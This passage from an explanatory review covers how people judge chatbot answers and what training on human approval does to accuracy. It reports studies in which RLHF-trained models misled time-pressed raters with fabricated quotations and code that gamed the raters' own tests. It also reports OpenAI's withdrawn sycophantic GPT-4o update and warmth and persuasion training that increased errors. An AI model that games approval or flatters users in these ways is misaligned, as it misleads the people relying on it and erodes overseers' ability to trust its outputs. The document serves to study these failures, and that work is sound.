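Here *z* measures how much longer answer A is, and *γ* is the effect of length. The regression estimates *γ* and the strengths together from the votes. LMSYS, which then ran the site, divided the difference in length by the two answers' combined length before rescaling it. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Three more terms cover headings, bold text and lists.

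Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. An advantage of one unit on the rescaled length measure would raise a model's chance of beating an equally strong one from 50% to about 56%. The effect is modest in any one comparison, but it adds up over thousands of votes when one model consistently writes more.

The correction changed some models' rankings considerably. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, fell from 6th to 11th place overall, and Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first. On difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first.

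The corrected ranking estimates which model people would prefer if the answers had the same length and formatting. It still doesn't rank models by accuracy, because those people may miss errors. The correction can also remove too much. An answer may be long because it shows its reasoning, and the reasoning may make it more accurate. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said that randomised trials would be needed to establish the effects of length and formatting.

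The site later extended the method to emojis and tone. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral was defined as "calm, factual, straightforward, objective", which is how many people would want a factual question answered. Correcting for emojis and tone lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7.

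That version of Llama 4 had already caused a dispute. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to optimise for human preference. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a wider problem, in which some companies tested models privately on the site and reported only selected scores. A company that tests several versions before publishing one can choose the style voters like best, which makes the ranking a weaker guide to other qualities.

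Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began correcting a new set of votes for two more biases unrelated to the quality of an answer. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. In June, Arena also launched a ranking of AI agents that uses both votes and people's behaviour, such as retries and file downloads.

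### Citations and short answers

Many chatbots now search the web and cite what they find, which gives voters a way to check an answer. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on such systems in the spring of 2025. People tended to prefer answers with more citations. To test whether it mattered if the sources supported the claims, they had a language model compare claims with the cited pages in about 800 conversations. Voters favored irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285. They seem to have rewarded citations without opening them.

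The results are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. But if the citations themselves led people to prefer an answer, a model could win votes by adding links that do not support its answers. Readers would then be taking a citation as a sign that someone had checked, like the exact percentage in the summary of Illingworth's paper.

In *SciArena* (2025), a more specialised site that compares answers based on the scientific literature, voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attached to the claims. Length mattered less than in the search votes, with a coefficient of 0.141 against 0.33. Familiarity with the literature may explain this, since a person who knows a paper can often tell whether it supports a claim without opening it.

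The preference for longer answers also depends on the kind of question. Miroyan and colleagues found that it was less than half as strong when people were looking up a fact. Three paragraphs may help someone who wants advice but are of little use to someone looking up a date. So people prefer longer answers partly because they answer more of the question.

One study reports a strong preference for short answers with sources, but it is weak evidence. In *AI Should Be More Human, Not More Complex*, Esposito (2025) compared five AI search tools and found that 47% of people preferred the one whose sample answer was shortest, at 113 words. Esposito's own company makes that tool. The paper only estimates the number of participants, at 10,000, and shows the answers to just one question.

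### What a preference rating reveals about accuracy

Suppose a rater compares a correct answer with a wrong one. Let *d* be the chance that the rater notices the error, *p* the chance of choosing the correct answer after noticing, and *s* the chance of choosing it otherwise, on grounds such as style. Then

*P*(correct answer wins) = *d* × *p* + (1 − *d*) × *s*

The crowdworkers' ratings in Wu and Aji's study implied that a correct answer would beat one with major errors 59% of the time. The votes alone don't show how many errors the crowdworkers noticed. If *s* is 50%, they could have noticed 18% of the errors and always chosen the correct answer when they did, or noticed every error and still chosen the wrong answer 41% of the time.

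The formula also shows how style can outweigh accuracy. Suppose raters notice one error in five and always reject the answer when they do. Wrong answers will still win overall if their length or assertiveness wins them more than 62.5% of the remaining comparisons. Collecting more votes would not change this, because it would reduce the random variation in the result but not the bias raters share.

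A preference is also relative. When both answers are wrong, the rater still picks one, and a reward model trained on the choice learns to score that answer higher. The vote also doesn't record which claim decided it. An answer with nine true statements and one invented figure may deserve to beat a vague answer with no errors, but the vote counts in favour of the whole text, including the invented figure.

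Preference ratings are good evidence about things other than accuracy. As Miroyan and colleagues point out, only the person who asked a question knows what they were after, so their vote can show whether an answer was useful in a way that an outside expert might miss. Researchers can also use votes to measure how much accuracy matters to a particular group of raters, if they know beforehand which answer is wrong and keep the two alike in other respects, as Wu and Aji tried to do.

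## Whether readers notice the errors

In *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* (2026), researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested whether people who know a subject notice a fluent chatbot's errors. Participants who had passed a quiz on *The Lord of the Rings* judged chats that varied in fluency and in whether the chatbot made factual errors. Most missed the errors. Users rated a fluent chatbot that made errors as highly as a curt one that was accurate, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

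That tie is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose readers give the curt, correct chatbot 6 out of 10. The fluent, wrong one will also get 6 if fluency adds two points and errors subtract two, or if readers ignore both. To measure how much errors lower ratings, researchers have to compare two equally fluent chats, one right and one wrong. Since most readers missed the errors, the errors probably lowered ratings only slightly, in which case a small gain from fluency was enough to offset them.

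Passing the quiz also doesn't prove that readers knew the facts the chatbot got wrong. Someone can know who carried the Ring to Mordor without knowing the name of Théoden's sword. If the false statements concerned details like the sword, many readers were in the same position as anyone reading about an unfamiliar subject. The result would be more worrying if the quiz had covered the facts the chatbot got wrong, because readers would have missed errors they had the knowledge to catch.

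People do miss errors of that kind. Erickson and Mattson showed in 1981 that many people who know the story of Noah still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. The best way to tell whether readers missed an error through ignorance or inattention is to ask each reader about each falsified fact, mixing these questions with many others so that they don't give the errors away.

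### Trusting less and telling answers apart

Many studies measure how much people trust answers, which is easier than measuring whether they can pick out the wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a reader gives each answer an 85% chance of being right. The reader is overconfident by 15 percentage points. If a warning lowers their estimate to 70% for every answer, their confidence matches the chatbot's overall accuracy, but they still can't tell which 30 answers are wrong.

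In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), participants read a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with its explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the model's accuracy, and their estimates were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the probabilities the model assigned to its own answers. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

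When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations so that their wording matched the model's probabilities, people's confidence became more realistic and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So the probabilities of these models, all from 2024 or earlier, contained useful information about their reliability that their usual wording did not convey to readers. This is further evidence against the claim that a language model can't track when it is likely to be wrong.

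A more recent experiment found that people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated a chatbot's answers on three topics before learning which were correct. They trusted the correct answers more, but only by 0.084 standard deviations. If the trust scores follow a bell curve, a random correct answer will score higher than a random wrong one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

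The answers in this experiment also carried different signs of reliability, such as a source or a statement of the chatbot's confidence. Participants trusted answers with a confidence label 0.13 standard deviations more than answers with a percentage, and answers with a source label 0.16 more. Both differences are small, but larger than the difference in trust between right and wrong answers. The topic also mattered more than correctness. Participants did slightly better when they rated accuracy instead of trust, but correctness still explained less than 1% of the variation in their ratings.

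### Advice that was almost always wrong

A reader who can't tell whether an answer is right can still decline to rely on it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people do this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. (Quattrociocchi and Capraro also helped propose the idea of epistemia.) In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They could always say that they didn't know, and some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked details that online text rarely mentions, so the model nearly always got them wrong.

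In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers from the model. This time, people without AI declined 44% and people with it declined 3%.

The remaining three experiments used the recorded answers and added a financial incentive for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question.

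| How the AI's answer appeared | Payment for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, with reminders of any payment | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, with reminders of any payment | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
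| Automatically, with reminders of any payment | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatically, with reminders of any payment | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups in three experiments, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. In the first experiment, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In the unpaid group, confidence averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

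The added wrong answers replaced correct answers as well as admissions of ignorance. In the first row of the table, people without AI got 55% of the questions wrong, and people with it got 89% wrong. About half of that increase matches the fall in "I don't know" answers, and the other half the fall in correct ones. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that some people gave up answers they knew, or could have worked out, for a confident suggestion that was wrong.

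Some of those lost answers may have been lucky guesses, because the marking was lenient. "A car" counted as correct for the question about which vehicle a character called Monica drives, and green, brown and blue were all accepted as the turtle's colour. Someone without AI could therefore be marked right for guessing "a car", while copying the AI's "Fiat 500" was marked wrong. The researchers also counted blank answers and random typing as "I don't know", and a careless participant with AI could have copied its answer instead.

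The scores suggest that people copied most of what they saw. Of the 18 recorded answers, three for each question, at least one was correct under the researchers' marking scheme because it said the turtle was green. Another said a football team wore white with dark blue trim, which might earn a point because "white" was acceptable. A person who copied everything would therefore have scored between about 6% and 11%. The unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%.

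This is much more deference than earlier research on advice would predict. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. But participants in that research generally had an estimate to start from, while someone who has never noticed what Monica drives has nothing to weigh against the advice.

Payment made people somewhat more careful. In the first paid experiment, they asked the AI about 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. Under this payment rule, a guess is worth making only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, the same threshold that Kalai and colleagues give for a model that loses a point for each error. People with AI were right on about 18% of the questions they answered, so they should have declined to answer far more often. At these rates, they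 would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 7 cents for people without AI.

None of the three experiments supported Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that payment would do less to bring back "I don't know" answers when AI was available. Where payment had an effect, it was about as large with AI as without, though the sums were tiny and larger ones might do more. The researchers didn't record whether people looked the answers up elsewhere, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from searching the web.

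### What the choice of questions means

The experiments used questions that the model got wrong. If it had usually been right, people who copied its answers would have scored well, and the experiments could not have shown whether they had thought about those answers. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this choice of questions also rules out the explanation that people were sensibly delegating to a reliable tool.

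It rules this out as a description of the tool, but the participants did not know how the researchers had picked the questions. A person whose usual chatbot is right nine times out of ten has good reason to expect a useful answer from this one. Whether they are being careless depends on what they could have noticed, and a plausible statement about a cartoon turtle shows few signs of being wrong.

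Because of how the questions were chosen, the fall from 27.5% to 9.2% also can't be taken as the effect of AI on accuracy in general. Someone who copies every answer is exactly as accurate as the AI, so copying would have beaten the unaided score on these questions if the AI had been right more than 27.5% of the time. Copying hurt people here but would help them on most everyday questions.

Newer models would have produced a different result. In July 2026 the researchers put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models were often right on five of them, but all three were wrong about Monica's vehicle, a blue Toyota Aygo. GPT-5.5's answer was a scooter, Gemini's was that she had no car of her own, and Claude's was a different Toyota, the Auris, with a citation to a database of cars in films. An error like Claude's may be harder for a reader to notice, because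 it is small, comes with a source and follows a run of good answers. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the AI is usually right.

### Conversational style

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) tested whether a conversational style makes false information more believable. They told 477 people that the task was to help test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one sample prompt and received an answer containing false information, written in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

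People who received the more conversational answers found the information more credible. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational style seems to keep people from applying what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotion. In an earlier abstract, for a conference paper with the same design and number of participants, they instead suggested that a chatty assistant feels more like another person. The evidence that style affects trust is therefore stronger than the evidence for either explanation.

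A friendly tone doesn't always make people more gullible. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had people complete a difficult quiz with a chatbot and found that they were less susceptible to its errors when it was polite. The two results may be compatible, since a chatbot can be polite without being chatty. The studies also measured different things, and a person can call a chatbot credible after one exchange but still reject its answer when a quiz score depends on it.

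In another experiment, *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt (2025) showed 606 people videos of a chatbot that varied in how human-like its wording was and whether it said it was uncertain. The effects were more mixed than they had predicted. These findings give little support for a rule telling raters to distrust friendly answers, which would also penalise friendly answers that are correct.

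### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An explanation can make an error more persuasive, though it might also help readers find the error by giving them more to check. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model, whether it was right or wrong.

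People relied less on wrong answers when the answers included sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves. A reader can spot a contradiction without knowing anything about the subject. If a river is described as flowing north in one sentence and south in another, at least one of the sentences is false. But many wrong answers are consistent, including the summary with the claim that poetry improves memory by 27%. Training a model to avoid contradictions without making it more accurate would remove one of the few clues that readers can use.

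The result for sources seems to conflict with the votes Miroyan and colleagues collected, in which people rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. The different tasks may explain this. Kim and colleagues' participants had to answer a question with a right answer, which gave them a reason to look at the sources, while Miroyan and colleagues' voters only had to say which answer they liked. If so, adding sources will help raters only when their task requires them to read the sources.

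### Warnings and ways to check

A warning can make people distrust every answer, so they reject more wrong answers but also more correct ones. Suppose a reader rejects 20% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If a warning raises these figures to 40% and 30%, the reader catches twice as many errors, but the gap between the two rates is still ten percentage points, and a good warning would widen it.

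In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people rated the accuracy of answers that were genuine, slightly wrong or badly wrong, with or without a warning that the content might be inaccurate. They rated the genuine answers highest, the slightly wrong ones next and the badly wrong ones lowest. The warning lowered ratings of the false answers without significantly lowering ratings of the genuine ones, so it seems to have helped people tell them apart.

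The ordering also shows that people can notice errors without looking anything up, at least when the errors are large enough. Readers will notice absurd mistakes but miss a changed date, so a study's results depend on which errors the researchers plant. Small errors are probably the bigger problem for training AI, since a capable model rarely makes absurd ones.

Liao and Sundar found warnings less useful. Their experiment compared four versions of the health assistant. One had no means of checking, and another had a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. The other two had a button for checking whether evidence backed the answer, which people had to press before going on in one version and could skip in the other. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that the icon was not enough to lower trust, which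 fell only among people who pressed a button.

The two studies tested slightly different things. Nahar and colleagues showed people a mixture of true and false answers, so a warned reader could compare them and judge which looked doubtful. Liao and Sundar's participants saw a single answer and had nothing to compare it to. People may also have learned to ignore small icons, since many chatbots already display a notice that they can make mistakes. Ye and colleagues, who combined research on repetition, also found that warnings made no reliable difference.

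When checking was optional, nearly half of the people pressed the button, and they may have been suspicious already. Their lower trust could therefore be the reason they pressed it rather than a result of pressing it. Comparing everyone who had to press the button with everyone who had no button avoids this problem, because people were assigned to those groups at random. But since every answer in the experiment was false, a tool that made people distrust all health information would have looked as successful as one that helped them find errors.

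Fewer people seem to check outside the laboratory, where finding a reliable source is also harder than pressing a button on the screen. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 cross-checked the chatbot's answers, and 30 followed its advice. Both proportions were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. Perhaps some people didn't check because they didn't intend to act on the answer, which would be reasonable, but the survey is too small to show how common this was.

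### Medical answers judged by lay people

Most patients lack the knowledge to judge whether a medical answer is right, and a wrong one can hurt them. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) gave 300 people answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers for an online health service. A language model had generated the others, which physicians had sorted by high and low accuracy.

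Participants could not reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice. Some of that advice was potentially harmful or would have led people to seek medical care they did not need.

As in the Radboud study, style could explain part of this. A doctor replying on a website may write briefly, while a language model writes several tidy paragraphs, and readers might favor the fuller answer while thinking less of its content. Comparing accurate with inaccurate AI answers better shows whether readers detect errors, because the same model wrote both. The study used a model released before 2025, and current models make fewer medical errors, but lay readers have no more medical knowledge than before to help them spot the remaining ones.

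### Asking a question and reading someone else's

In the Radboud study, people judged chats they were not part of, and Kellij and Kerstholt's participants watched videos. These experiments are better controlled because everyone sees the same words. But a person who reads someone else's chat has no use for the answer and may skim it. Someone asking their own question has more reason to care and can ask a follow-up when something seems odd. However, people usually ask because they don't know the answer, and an answer addressed to them may be more persuasive than one written for someone else.

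Liao and Sundar's experiment falls in between, because participants picked a prompt from a list and sent it themselves. Sundar suggested to McVerry that conversational AI persuades partly because its answers seem tailored to the user's exact question. If so, studies of transcripts will underestimate how much people believe a chatbot when they use it themselves.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that had been told to argue either for or against it and was allowed to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower people's belief in the theory, and arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. People who talked to the model that argued for the conspiracy rated it as more informative and more collaborative than the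 other group rated the model that argued against it.

These lies were deliberate, so the experiment is a poor guide to how persuasive accidental errors would be. More encouragingly, large changes of mind were more common among people who heard the case against the conspiracy, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. The arguments for the conspiracy also had little influence on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while the arguments against it greatly improved them. How far an AI seems to have misled people can therefore depend on whether researchers measure their stated beliefs or what they are willing to tell others.

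Raters are most like the Radboud readers, because they usually judge answers to questions that somebody else asked. They see the answer whether they want it or not, as people did in the last experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, where people with AI declined only 1% of the questions without payment and 7% with it. But people in that experiment had to answer questions, not judge answers. Telling raters to look for errors might make them more alert, as long as they have some way of finding errors. Even then they will not find every error, since the programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study could run the code and still missed many of the wrong answers.

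## What happens when models are trained on human approval

Researchers have tested whether training a model on raters' approval makes its mistakes harder to notice, but the best-known experiment has drawn a serious rebuttal. Other evidence comes from a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew, models trained to be warm or persuasive, and training that rewards accuracy directly.

### Correctness, approval and the proxy

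Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards, or ways of scoring a model's answers. The first is true correctness, which developers want but usually need experts with plenty of time to measure. The second is human approval, which is an ordinary rater's judgment under a time limit. Even human approval is too expensive to collect for every output during training, so developers use a third reward as a proxy, usually a reward model.

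A model can score better on the proxy and win more approval without being right more often. Let *c* be the share of its answers that are correct, *a* the share of correct answers that raters approve, and *f* the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

approval = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

Suppose half the answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then 60%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, and raters approve 60% of them, overall approval rises to 70%, but still only half the answers are correct.

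The same formula shows that a model may earn little extra approval in training by being correct. With the original figures, correcting ten wrong answers in every hundred raises approval by only four points, because raters already approved four of the ten and will still reject two after the correction. The gain shrinks as errors become more convincing. If raters approve 60% of wrong answers, the same improvement raises approval by only two points.

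A proxy learned from raters tends to share their blind spots, and training produces outputs that score well on it, for whatever reason. This doesn't require the model to intend to deceive anyone. Wen and colleagues call the result "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended".

### Readers with three minutes, programmers with ten

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the reading task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The gold labels came from groups of three to five people who had read the passages without a time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all its tests, an average of 34 per program.

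They used two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. For reading, they tried two proxies: a task-specific reward model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they first studied how programmers check code. The programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers replaced human judgment with a proxy that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. The proxy's results had a 0.59 correlation with human judgments, close to the correlation between different people's judgments (0.63).

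Wen and colleagues hired 45 freelance readers and dropped ten after a trial, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. After the training, the remaining 35 readers and 10 students experienced in Python judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The 35 readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

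The readers could see the source passage but had only three minutes per answer. Reading a 5,000-token passage takes most people about 15 minutes, so they had to skim for the relevant lines or rely on the model's argument. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and proxy | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
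| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Readers with the passage available were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On programming, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount, which is consistent with nearly all the extra approvals going to wrong programs.

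Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers under the two proxies and for 90% of the programmers, so a few gullible raters could not have produced these results. Raters also didn't put in less effort after RLHF. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on the programs written after it, compared with 540 on those written before.

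The false positive rates are based on only about 100 questions per task, those the model got wrong both before and after training. Each rate is therefore uncertain by several points, but that uncertainty is unlikely to explain rises of 18 to 24 points. The programming result is statistically the weakest because it depends on ten people.

### How the wrong answers persuaded

Before RLHF, the reading model often argued inconsistently, which gave readers a clue that its answer was wrong. In one case, it began by defending answer A and ended up defending B. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, so readers could no longer rely on that clue.

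Both versions invented evidence, but the later version's was more convincing. In an argument about open-access journals, it supplied quotations and sums of money that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. It also quoted real lines from the passage selectively. A rater can catch an invented quotation by searching the passage for it, but that search won't show whether the real quotations were chosen misleadingly.

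After training, the programs were harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which wrong programs now often passed. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written before training passed 58.3% of the official tests and the one written after training passed only 26.8%, but the second passed every test the rater had written. Programs written after training also contained fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

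To test whether the proxy was the cause, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had raters judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the proxies.

On the reading task, this comparison changed two things at once. The proxies had scored the model's arguments, but the new reward depended only on its answer, so nothing in training improved the arguments. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and readers often chose "unsure". The programming comparison is easier to interpret because it changed only whether a program had to pass two easy tests or all the tests. Raters became more confident and better calibrated on the programming task.

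Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations. This type of probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF.

### The dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the training setup may explain much of the effect. They reproduced the experiment's finding that the proxy reward rose while accuracy did not, but their copies of the reading model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

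They found a likely cause in the code, which cut each passage to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that the remaining text was not enough to answer 86% to 88% of the questions, so the reading model usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward model couldn't recognise the right answer either, because it received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. Training could still make the arguments sound more convincing, and one way to do that was to invent quotations.

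Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, and had the model justify its answer before giving it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full passage.

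They report finding no reward hacking, meaning a gain in reward without the intended improvement, even with the shortened passages. But they counted it only if accuracy fell as the reward rose. A model that earned more reward while its accuracy stayed near chance would not count, although it would fit Wen and colleagues' account.

In a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often truncates texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have the same problem. They had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither choice, and that the human judges in the earlier work it followed had other aids.

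Chandna and colleagues retrained the model only for the reading task with the Arena-based reward, and they did not ask people to judge the new model's answers. For the programming task, they found that the original study's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense programs, but they did not repeat the training.

The original figures are therefore a poor estimate of what careful training does, even for small models. They are better evidence about training in which nobody checks answers against the source. The readers' verdicts are also still useful evidence about people, because readers accepted more wrong answers from the later model even though they had the passage. Wen and colleagues did not vary the deadline, so its effect is unknown. Nobody has published a repeat of the human study with a current model.

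*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related effect in a separate experiment that compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a test set about marketplaces, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. A rater who checked each claim separately could miss paltering because every sentence could be true.

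### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Unlike paid raters, users have no instructions and judge answers to their own questions.

OpenAI described one such case in 2025. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. It also validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

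OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a longer account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including an additional reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

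OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. Because user approval had also helped shape the update, the trial was unlikely to reveal that users were approving of the wrong things.

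This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, not an experiment. Several changes happened at once, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed, and OpenAI did not report whether the update made more factual errors. It said it had mostly used its hallucination tests to track progress, and promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a release.

### Training for warmth

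Agreeing with a user's false belief is both sycophantic and factually wrong. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether changing a model's style could make such errors more common. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations in a warmer tone without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to write like the warmer versions.

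The warm models made more errors than the original models on all four sets of questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, and the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives larger increases, of 10 to 30 points.

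The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London. It also widened, to 11.9 points, when the user expressed sadness. A friendly model may therefore be less accurate in the kind of conversation where people most want a friendly answer.

Fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same answers. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. They seem to have kept most of their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for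 length only reduced the average increase in their error rate to 6.99 points.

Raters played no part in this training, so the study does not show that approval caused the errors, but it suggests another way approval could cause them. If raters prefer warm answers, rewarding their choices will make a model warmer, and the extra errors may follow even if raters never favour a wrong answer over an equally warm right one. The study used models from 2024, and companies may have better ways to make a model friendly. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but did not test this.

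### Training for persuasion

A larger study rewarded changes in people's beliefs. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models instructed to persuade them. The researchers then used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims. The checking model's accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

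Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With the open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

The loss of accuracy was much larger between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not published what it changed, so the cause is unclear. Instructing the March version to use facts and evidence made it even more persuasive but cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

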